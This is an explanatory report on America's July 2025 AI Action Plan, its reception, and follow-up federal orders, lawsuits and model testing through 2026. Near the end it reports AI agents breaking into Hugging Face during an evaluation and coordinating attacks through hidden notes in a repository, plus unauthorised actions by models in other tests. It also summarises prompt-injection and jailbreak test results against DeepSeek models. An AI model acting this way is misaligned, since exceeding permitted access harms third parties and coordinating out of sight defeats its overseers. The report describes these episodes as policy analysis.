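# America's AI Action Plan of July 2025: what it says, how it was received and what became of it

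## What the plan is and where it came from

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). It contains about a hundred recommendations to federal agencies, grouped under three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. It replaced the Biden administration's approach, which had put more weight on monitoring the most capable models for danger.

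The main instrument of that approach was Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Executive orders are written instructions from the president that bind federal agencies but cannot override a statute, so Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to reach private companies. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any model known at the time had needed, had to report the training run to the Commerce Department, along with its measures against theft of the model and the results of its safety tests. The order also required each agency to name a chief AI officer, and the White House budget office to write minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

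Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and gave White House staff 180 days to write an action plan. The new order's policy statement was a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI, so nearly all the substance had to come from the plan.

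The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists three authors: Michael Kratsios, the office's director; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his other role as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who worked on the text at OSTP, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that it took months of research and writing, and that he thought rounds of comment from other agencies had made it much stronger. Trump launched the plan with a speech and three executive orders: "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" and "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack".

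### What the public and the companies asked for

OSTP invited public comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 of them. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reviewed them in *AI in every home* and counted 755 from organisations and the rest from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about companies training AI on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright, but Trump sided with the companies in his launch speech, saying that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. Organisations also often asked for a federal privacy law and for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, and IAPP found neither in the plan.

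The big AI developers did better, though OpenAI did not get the request it had put first, which was pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the Commerce Department in return for relief from state rules. Google asked for pre-emption of state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its comment that only Congress can pre-empt state law. The plan goes about as far as the executive can alone, by directing agencies that award AI funding to consider a state's AI rules before they fund it. OpenAI also wanted a policy that kept models free to learn from copyrighted material, but the plan addresses neither that request nor the opposite one.

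Anthropic (2025) asked for a larger government role in some areas. It wanted the Commerce Department to keep its AI Safety Institute, which tested models for dangerous abilities, and it argued that the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them appeared. The plan calls for the institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test models, but only in partnership with developers. Anthropic also proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The plan would speed up permits but sets no target. The plan is closest to Anthropic's proposals on the government's own use of AI. The company suggested going through every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video and adding AI to it, and under the plan agencies would give a language model to every employee whose work could benefit.

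OpenAI and Anthropic wanted different export policies, though both accepted limits on sales to China. OpenAI wanted more countries to be able to buy American AI freely, while Anthropic wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip designed for that market, and to lower the number of chips that buyers in many other countries could order without review. The plan partly meets both positions, with an export programme for allies and new controls on parts for chip-making machines, but it does not name the H20. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's comment and that strict export controls and transparency standards for developers should come next.

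*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), covers all the comments. The researchers closely read 45 submissions from companies, venture capital firms, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups. They used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to label every comment by type of sender and by up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In a trial, Gemini's labels matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in about 99% of cases for type of sender and about 85% for worldview. Gemini discarded 485 comments as too vague, unserious or off topic. That left 16 from big technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society".

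They found that companies disagreed about regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon pressed for speed and few rules. Microsoft and IBM preferred voluntary standards, arguing that customers will not adopt what they do not trust. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation of any kind, and Anthropic was one of the few companies to argue for safety requirements. Advocacy groups wanted bias audits and legal redress, while companies rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination in their letters. Many companies also wanted federal law to override state laws, while advocacy groups tended to welcome the states' experiments.

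The close reading supports these contrasts better than the machine labelling does. Two models can agree and both be wrong, and Carvão and colleagues report some corrections by hand but no test of the labels against a sample coded by people. Their instructions also determined part of the result, because they had the model assign any comment that presented American leadership as a matter of international competition to the national security hawks. The "civil society" category puts JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and every trade association in the same group as private citizens. The discarded comments included one declaring that AI has no place in America's future, which is surely an opinion about AI policy.

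The working paper came out in June 2025, too early to compare the comments with the plan. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Whose Voice Counts* by modelling the topics in both. They found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns (security, policy, development) and gives less room to the effects of AI on life, which individuals wrote about. Days before the launch, a coalition of more than 90 labour, consumer and civil society groups had made the stronger claim that Big Tech interests wrote the plan, in a statement released by the AI Now Institute.

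Shared topics cannot show that the comments shaped the plan. Executive Order 14179 had announced the direction before anyone commented, and an administration that already favoured fast building might have written much the same document without reading the comments. Some of the plan plainly came from inside the administration, since IAPP found that only a few organisations had cared about "woke AI", which the plan makes a priority.

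### A hundred recommendations and no new money

The plan is advisory. IAPP pointed out that it has no force of law and, unlike the three launch-day orders, no direct authority over agencies. It also provides no funding. In Hyperdimensional, Ball described it as a list of steps that agencies could take over one to three years with the funding and legal powers they already had. The plan's structure largely reflects this. Each part describes a problem in a paragraph or two and then lists "Recommended Policy Actions", usually with an agency to lead each one, and leaves out anything that would need a new statute.

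Counts of the plan's actions differ. At the launch, the White House said there were more than 90, a figure repeated in InfoQ's *The White House Releases National AI Strategy Focused on Innovation, Infrastructure* (2025). *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103. That is the number of bullets in the full text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. One bullet, on building national security evaluations, appears twice. Others contain several instructions to several agencies, and splitting them up by agency brings the count to between 125 and 150. The White House presumably merged some bullets to get its lower number.

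The innovation pillar is the largest and most varied. It begins with deregulation. OSTP is to ask businesses which federal regulations hinder them, and the Federal Trade Commission's AI investigations under Biden are to be reviewed. The pillar also includes automated laboratories and a research programme on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain this, and treats it as an obstacle to military use. Three other groups of actions in this pillar concern open models, workers and the government's own adoption of AI.

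Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. The plan favours them mostly for practical reasons: start-ups need not depend on one supplier, organisations can keep sensitive data in house, and academics can experiment on the model itself. The other reason is geopolitical, since open models could become world standards in some fields. The proposed actions are modest compared with the praise. Developers still decide what to release, and the government would help mainly by giving academics more computing power through the National AI Research Resource and by fostering a financial market where small buyers could get computing time without signing long contracts. According to the Wilson Center, by August 2026 the research resource had supported more than 600 teams, but the government had not created the market.

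Companies had already disagreed about openness in their comments, with Meta and IBM supporting it and Anthropic asking for export limits on certain model weights. The dispute has since intensified. The Wilson Center calls Anthropic an "ardent opponent" of open-source AI and reports that Nvidia and other American companies formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in response.

Under the plan, the Labor Department is to set up a hub that studies AI's effect on jobs and prepares scenarios for different levels of disruption. It is also to use its existing discretionary funds to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. The Treasury is to clarify that employers can pay for many kinds of AI training tax-free. So far the Labor Department has issued an AI literacy framework, opened an apprenticeship portal and announced about $50 million in retraining grants, or roughly 30 cents per member of the American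 labour force.

The plan also calls for the government to use AI heavily itself. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, is to offer a toolbox that lets any agency choose among several AI models, and agencies are to lend each other staff with AI skills. The Defense Department is to list tasks for automation, permanently automate those where it works, and arrange priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. The purchasing tools now exist. But the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and the Wilson Center saw limited evidence that the tools have made the government a better buyer.

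The infrastructure pillar starts with electricity. The plan says that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has quickly built out its grid. It calls for agencies to exempt more data-centre work from full environmental review, offer federal land for building, and keep existing power stations from closing too early. It also calls for training the electricians and air-conditioning technicians needed for the construction.

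The plan's international pillar calls on the Commerce Department to assemble packages of American chips, models and applications for sale to friendly countries, and to extend export controls to components of chip-making equipment. It also includes CAISI's tests of frontier models for national security risks, and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

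### The argument for racing

What holds these pieces together is an argument in the opening lines of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In steps, it runs:

1. The United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.
2. Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the models together with the chips, power, companies and users around them, will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits.
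3. The government should therefore speed up the building and adoption of American AI.

The plan cites the space race as a precedent, though the comparison is slightly awkward because the race to the Moon had a definite end. In its pillar on diplomacy, the plan further explains why the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. It argues that countries that cannot get American technology will turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

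Critics have mostly questioned what winning the AI race would achieve. In *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, written before the plan appeared, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge argued that winning matters only if the American people are the winners, and that racing without regard to direction wins nothing. The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *America's AI Action Plan*, objected that the plan suits only those who think AI is safe in Big Tech's hands and who see no human rights problem in AI or in climate change. Both objections are compatible with believing that China is a serious competitor.

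Defenders reply that the country gets ahead by giving American firms freedom. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* connects the plan to Sacks's line that the government has to "let the private sector cook". In its comment, OpenAI had argued for urgency, saying that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also said that state AI laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

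If that reasoning holds, almost any domestic safeguard helps a rival, which is why the race premise has so much influence in the plan and worries its critics so much. But the race alone doesn't imply that safeguards help rivals. Anthropic accepted the same premise and concluded that the government should build up its capacity to test models and tighten chip controls. The two companies wanted different things done quickly, so the premise isn't enough to determine which safeguards are worth their drawbacks.

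### Progress by August 2026

The Wilson Center audited all 103 recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress and 33 not publicly verifiable. By that count, just under 60% were at least partly implemented.

The auditors describe their standard as strict and requiring public verification, but say little else about their method. They do not define the line between "in progress" and "partially implemented", which matters because more than half the list is in the second category. Some of the 33 blanks may be secret work, since several recommendations concern intelligence agencies. They also count every bullet equally, so revised cybersecurity playbooks count as much as a strategy for the national grid.

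"Complete" also has a narrow meaning here, referring only to a public administrative output. Most of the audit's evidence consists of guidance, requests for information, funding notices, site selections and the like. The Wilson Center found no finished data centres or delivered megawatts that it could attribute to the plan. Some of the visible progress began before the plan came out. The Energy Department identified its 16 candidate sites for data centres in April 2025, three months earlier.

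## State AI laws, ideological bias and data-centre permits

### State laws and federal money

Three weeks before the White House published the plan, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much harsher provision against state AI laws. In May 2025, a House committee had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. According to Senator Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), a Senate draft kept the ten years but made the ban a condition for grants from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42 billion fund that helps states extend internet access.

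The plan also uses federal money as leverage, in milder terms. It tells the White House budget office to work with agencies so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit the funding if the state's rules may make it less effective. The legal publication National Law Review called this a "second bite at the apple". But the plan tells the federal government not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

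The plan does not define either half of that policy. In a statement reported by TechTarget, Grace Gedye of the advocacy group Consumer Reports said the plan creates confusion for states, including about which federal funds they could lose. In *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected closer scrutiny of California, Colorado, Utah and Texas simply because they had AI laws.

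New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a good test of the plan's wording on state AI laws. From January 2027, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties but allows 15 days to report an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares both laws with a third such law in Illinois.

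The RAISE Act is arguably burdensome, because a developer has to keep lawyers and engineers ready for a 72-hour deadline in New York and a different one in California. It is also arguably prudent, since it exempts every start-up and requires companies to disclose their safety practices but not to seek permission before releasing a model. The plan doesn't specify whether agencies should weigh the cost to the developer, the number of developers affected or the danger the law addresses.

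The funding test doesn't settle the question either. Suppose an agency gives a New York college money to train AI technicians. The RAISE Act places no duty on the college, so it cannot make the grant less effective, even if it burdens OpenAI. If the agency instead counts anything that slows AI companies in the state as a hindrance, almost every AI law fails the test, including the prudent ones the plan promises to spare.

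### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025, Trump replaced this loose standard with a more aggressive one in Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include at least those laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The second category could cover the RAISE Act, which mostly requires disclosure. S&P Global reported that two members of Congress asked the department in February 2026 to list both the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law.

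Much of the order depends on that list. States on it were to become ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for BEAD money left over after networks were built. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication. Agencies were also to consider whether they could limit other grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or agreed not to enforce one while receiving the money. An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, could choose laws from the list or find others itself.

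A memo of 9 January 2026 created the task force. The Commerce Department missed the 11 March deadline for both the list and the broadband rule, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that in June Arielle Roth, who runs the agency in charge of BEAD, told a House subcommittee there was "no final decision" on tying the remaining $20 billion or so to state AI laws. Senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance on 30 September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

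By the end of September no state had lost broadband money because of its AI law, though states with and without such laws were all waiting for their share. No agency appears to have withheld any other grant for that reason. California accepted its main BEAD grant in early November while disputing some federal conditions. But the disputed conditions concerned net neutrality and phone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area, according to Neenan (2026) in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

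### Colorado and Minnesota in court

States have faced lawsuits, however. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case and filed its own complaint (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026).

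The department essentially argues that Colorado's law pushed companies to treat people differently by race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. In its account, the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their systems treat groups defined by race or sex, and a company can do this only by looking at race and sex and adjusting its system accordingly. It adds that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Executive Order 14365 spells out two different grounds for challenging state laws, interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.

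No court ruled on the argument before the law changed. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while a request for an injunction was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when AI plays a material part in an important decision about them, and to offer human review where commercially reasonable. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in October that litigation over the remainder was continuing. The federal lawsuit may have sped up the law's replacement, but Colorado had already delayed the old law under pressure from industry.

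In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The choice is striking because few people would consider this ban the law most likely to threaten America's lead over China.

### Pre-emption in Congress

An executive order can't remove state laws, and lawsuits can remove them only one at a time, so Executive Order 14365 also called for a legislative proposal to Congress. The administration published the proposal in March 2026 as its National Policy Framework, which asks Congress to stop states from regulating how developers build models. The order had required the proposal to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. Those exemptions don't limit the task force's lawsuits.

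Bills since then have offered more in exchange for pre-emption than the 2025 moratorium did. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft reported in September goes further. It would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This would burden developers far more than the RAISE Act.

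Congress had passed neither by late October. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard may come too. States have kept legislating, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found them increasingly doing so six months after the order.

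In the plan, the White House called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to revisit Biden-era investigations and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, citing the plan as a reason.

### A new rule on political bias

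The plan's first pillar mostly removes rules, but it adds one on political bias. Under this rule, the government should buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological ...". PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes the plan's call for systems built "from the ground up" with freedom of speech in mind.

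Trump's launch-day order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" turned this into two principles for models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

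The order's chief example of an ideology is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Its main evidence is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. This was evidently Google's Gemini, which Google had adjusted to show a wider range of people and then had to suspend in February 2024.

In December 2025 the White House budget office required agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Before buying, agencies collect the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, and instructions for users. They also need a way for users to report biased answers. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the system. The order lets vendors comply largely by disclosing their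 instructions to the model and their evaluations, and they don't have to pass a set test of neutrality.

The plan also orders the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework. The cuts would be small, because the 2023 framework contains little about most of these topics, though one passage recommends diverse teams for judging AI risks. The edits could still change what counts as careful conduct under state law, because Colorado's original law and a Texas law gave companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's guidance.

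The usual objection to the order is that much political bias is unintended. A developer trains a model on a vast amount of text and then adjusts it using examples and ratings from people, and the model can pick up a political lean at either stage without anyone intending it. David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found that most scored left of centre. Models that had only the first stage of training scored near the centre, though their answers were often too incoherent to mean much. This suggests that the lean comes from the adjustments, but not that developers intended it.

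The order's wording partly reflects this point, since the neutrality principle forbids only what developers encode intentionally. It would forbid the instruction behind Gemini's images of Vikings. A political lean that comes from thousands of raters' choices would probably be allowed, unless the answers were also false. Questions such as how much to tax the rich also have no agreed neutral answer against which an agency could measure a model.

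Critics also argue that the government may not use its purchasing power to dictate what a private company's product expresses. The administration answers in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but may decline to buy ones it considers inaccurate. This is a fairly strong answer for federal purchases, since any customer may specify what it wants. It is weaker if companies sell everyone the same model and alter it to keep federal contracts.

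In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which any AI company that secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Executive Order 14365 had called for such a statement to use against state laws. If Colorado made a lender adjust an accurate model to even out results between groups, the reasoning goes, the state would be requiring deception, and federal law against deception would override that requirement.

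This reasoning assumes that the unadjusted result was the truthful one. A loan model trained on past lending may accurately reproduce old discrimination, and correcting for that would hardly deceive the applicant. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* added that Colorado's law never expressly required companies to embed ideological bias. In a comment urging withdrawal, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) and its partners argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by letting the commission decide which AI answers are accurate enough. They also argued that the commission cannot override state laws that Congress has left standing. The commission would presumably reply that it is policing undisclosed distortion, and fraud law has always limited what sellers may tell customers.

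### Permits for data centres

The plan treats environmental review as another obstacle. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of a major federal action, such as leasing public land to a developer. A "categorical exclusion" lets them skip the full study for types of action that normally do little harm. The plan asks for new exclusions for data centres. Trump's Executive Order 14318, also signed at the launch, tells agencies to identify exclusions they can use. It presumes that a federal loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review.

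The same order opens FAST-41, a permitting programme named after part of a 2015 transport law, to more data-centre projects. Under the programme, agencies must agree on a timetable for a project's permits, publish it on an online dashboard and explain any delay. The legal standards for each permit stay the same.

The order defines a data-centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about the average use of 80,000 American homes. A project qualifies for faster treatment if it adds that much demand, if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries selects it. Every data centre that fits the definition already meets the power requirement, so the spending threshold matters mainly for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as power lines, gas turbines and chip factories.

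The government has also offered its own land for data centres. On 24 July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its 16 candidate sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had hoped data centres would be running on its land by the end of 2027. The Air Force later offered land on five bases. The Wilson Center found no finished data centres to credit to the plan after 13 months, which is not surprising given how long such projects take.

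Faster federal permits may not help much, because most data centres stand on private land and depend on local zoning boards, state utility regulators and the grid. Local opposition has grown quickly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

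Executive Order 14318 can't overturn those votes. The administration has not asked Congress to overturn them either, because its proposal on pre-emption had to exempt state laws on data-centre infrastructure.

### Industry's praise and a rival plan

Free-market think tanks, technology companies and trade groups, including TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed the plan's approach to rules and permits. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* called it a "solid first step", and Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* noted that the review of existing rules matched the foundation's own testimony on promoting innovation. Anthropic supported the push for infrastructure and shared the concern about a patchwork of state laws, but it opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government did not.

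The coalition that had accused Big Tech of writing the plan called for a "People's AI Action Plan". By the launch, more than 100 groups had signed, including labour unions, parents' groups, environmental justice organisations and privacy advocates. They demanded a policy that put the public's well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security ahead of the interests of technology and oil companies. Their short statement names no agencies and drafts no rules, so it differs from the White House's plan more on whom AI policy should serve than on what any department should do next. In November 2026, voters took up its complaints about the air and water around data centres.

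## Testing frontier models and screening DNA orders

The plan would lift rules from AI companies in general, but it warns that the most capable models may create new national security risks "in the near future". It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI is to test frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in those weapons. According to the plan, American models should also be tested because they are ahead, so their abilities are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have soon.

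CAISI is also to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It is to work with the national security agencies to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in foreign systems used in American businesses and infrastructure.

All these instructions are addressed to agencies, so a developer can decline a test, release a model that did badly in one, and publish nothing about either. The plan sets no threshold for which models CAISI should test and doesn't specify any result that should delay a release. Mandatory testing would probably need a statute, but the Biden administration had obtained reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, so the omission of mandatory disclosure looks deliberate.

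### CAISI's evaluations

Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan. They noted that no statute establishes the centre, so it depends on the administration's goodwill, and said it needs proper funding. Its predecessor started in 2024 with up to $10 million from Congress, a small fraction of the budgets of the companies whose models the centre tests.

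CAISI gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, under Biden, while Google, Microsoft and xAI signed only in May 2026, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download and test those models without permission.

Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, shows how such a test works. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. The security results were more striking:

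- **Hijacking.** Testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while doing a task. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models.
- **Jailbreaking.** With a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
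- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The first two results concern weaknesses that outsiders can exploit. They don't show that the developer planted a backdoor, which is one of the dangers the plan names. A low jailbreak score is also weaker evidence of safety when a model's weights are public, because a determined user can retrain the model to stop refusing. A department that promotes American AI abroad has an interest in the outcome, but that is more a reason to repeat the tests than to dismiss them.

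CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it published a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether the model can build a working attack from it. The Wilson Center took the series of evaluations as proof of "an operating evaluation function", but found no public record of agencies using the results when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

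### Interpretability and incident response

Under the plan, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, is to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control means keeping a system within limits even if it behaves unexpectedly, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to mislead it. The plan also calls for a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for flaws.

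Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours enforceable federal rules, described this research as central to the plan. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers argued that military and intelligence agencies can create demand for interpretable and reliable systems. The Wilson Center's account of the plan's first year mentions no DARPA programme of this kind, so this may be one of the 33 recommendations that the auditors could not verify.

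The plan would have emergency cyber teams prepare for failures of AI systems, add AI to the government's cybersecurity playbooks, and create a centre where operators of critical infrastructure share warnings about AI threats. Janet Egan of CNAS drew a comparison with nuclear power, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. Egan's colleague Morgan Peirce welcomed the actions but called them insufficient, because government and companies should rehearse together before an incident as well as exchange information. Christopher Covino of IAPS wanted a standing group to coordinate the federal response when an incident hits several industries at once.

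Evaluations themselves caused the incidents of summer 2026, a possibility the plan does not cover. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board for sharing partial attacks and dividing up work. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models in its own evaluations. The plan treats evaluations as a way to discover danger and incidents as failures of systems in use, and it contains nothing on how to run a dangerous test safely.

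### The order of June 2026

The three executive orders issued at the plan's launch dealt with parts other than testing, and Jenny Marron of IAPS asked whether the security parts would get orders too. One came ten months later, after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington and Silicon Valley.

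Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. PPC Land quotes a consultant who attributes the delay to pushback from industry figures, including David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser. The draft had a 90-day window for government review, while the version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

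The process in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) runs as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's cyber abilities, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
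3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to secure critical infrastructure before others get it.

The order also rules out reading any of this as a licence requirement. But in the same month the administration placed a temporary export control on Anthropic's new system, limiting access for non-Americans, after Anthropic's partners reported ways of getting round its safeguards. The Wilson Center's account of the episode suggests that a voluntary review is less reassuring for developers than it sounds, because a company that skips it may still face an export control later.

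Agencies finished the detailed framework in early August, and the White House kept it private. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it defines neither condition clearly. Companies are to store a model in a high-security environment during the review, log everyone who uses it and limit employees' access. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict the use of unreleased models inside AI companies, which the plan did not do.

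The framework excludes open models, which fits the plan's support for them. But this leaves out the models that most worry US officials, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which CAISI can test only once they are public. Some makers of open models wanted to be included because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

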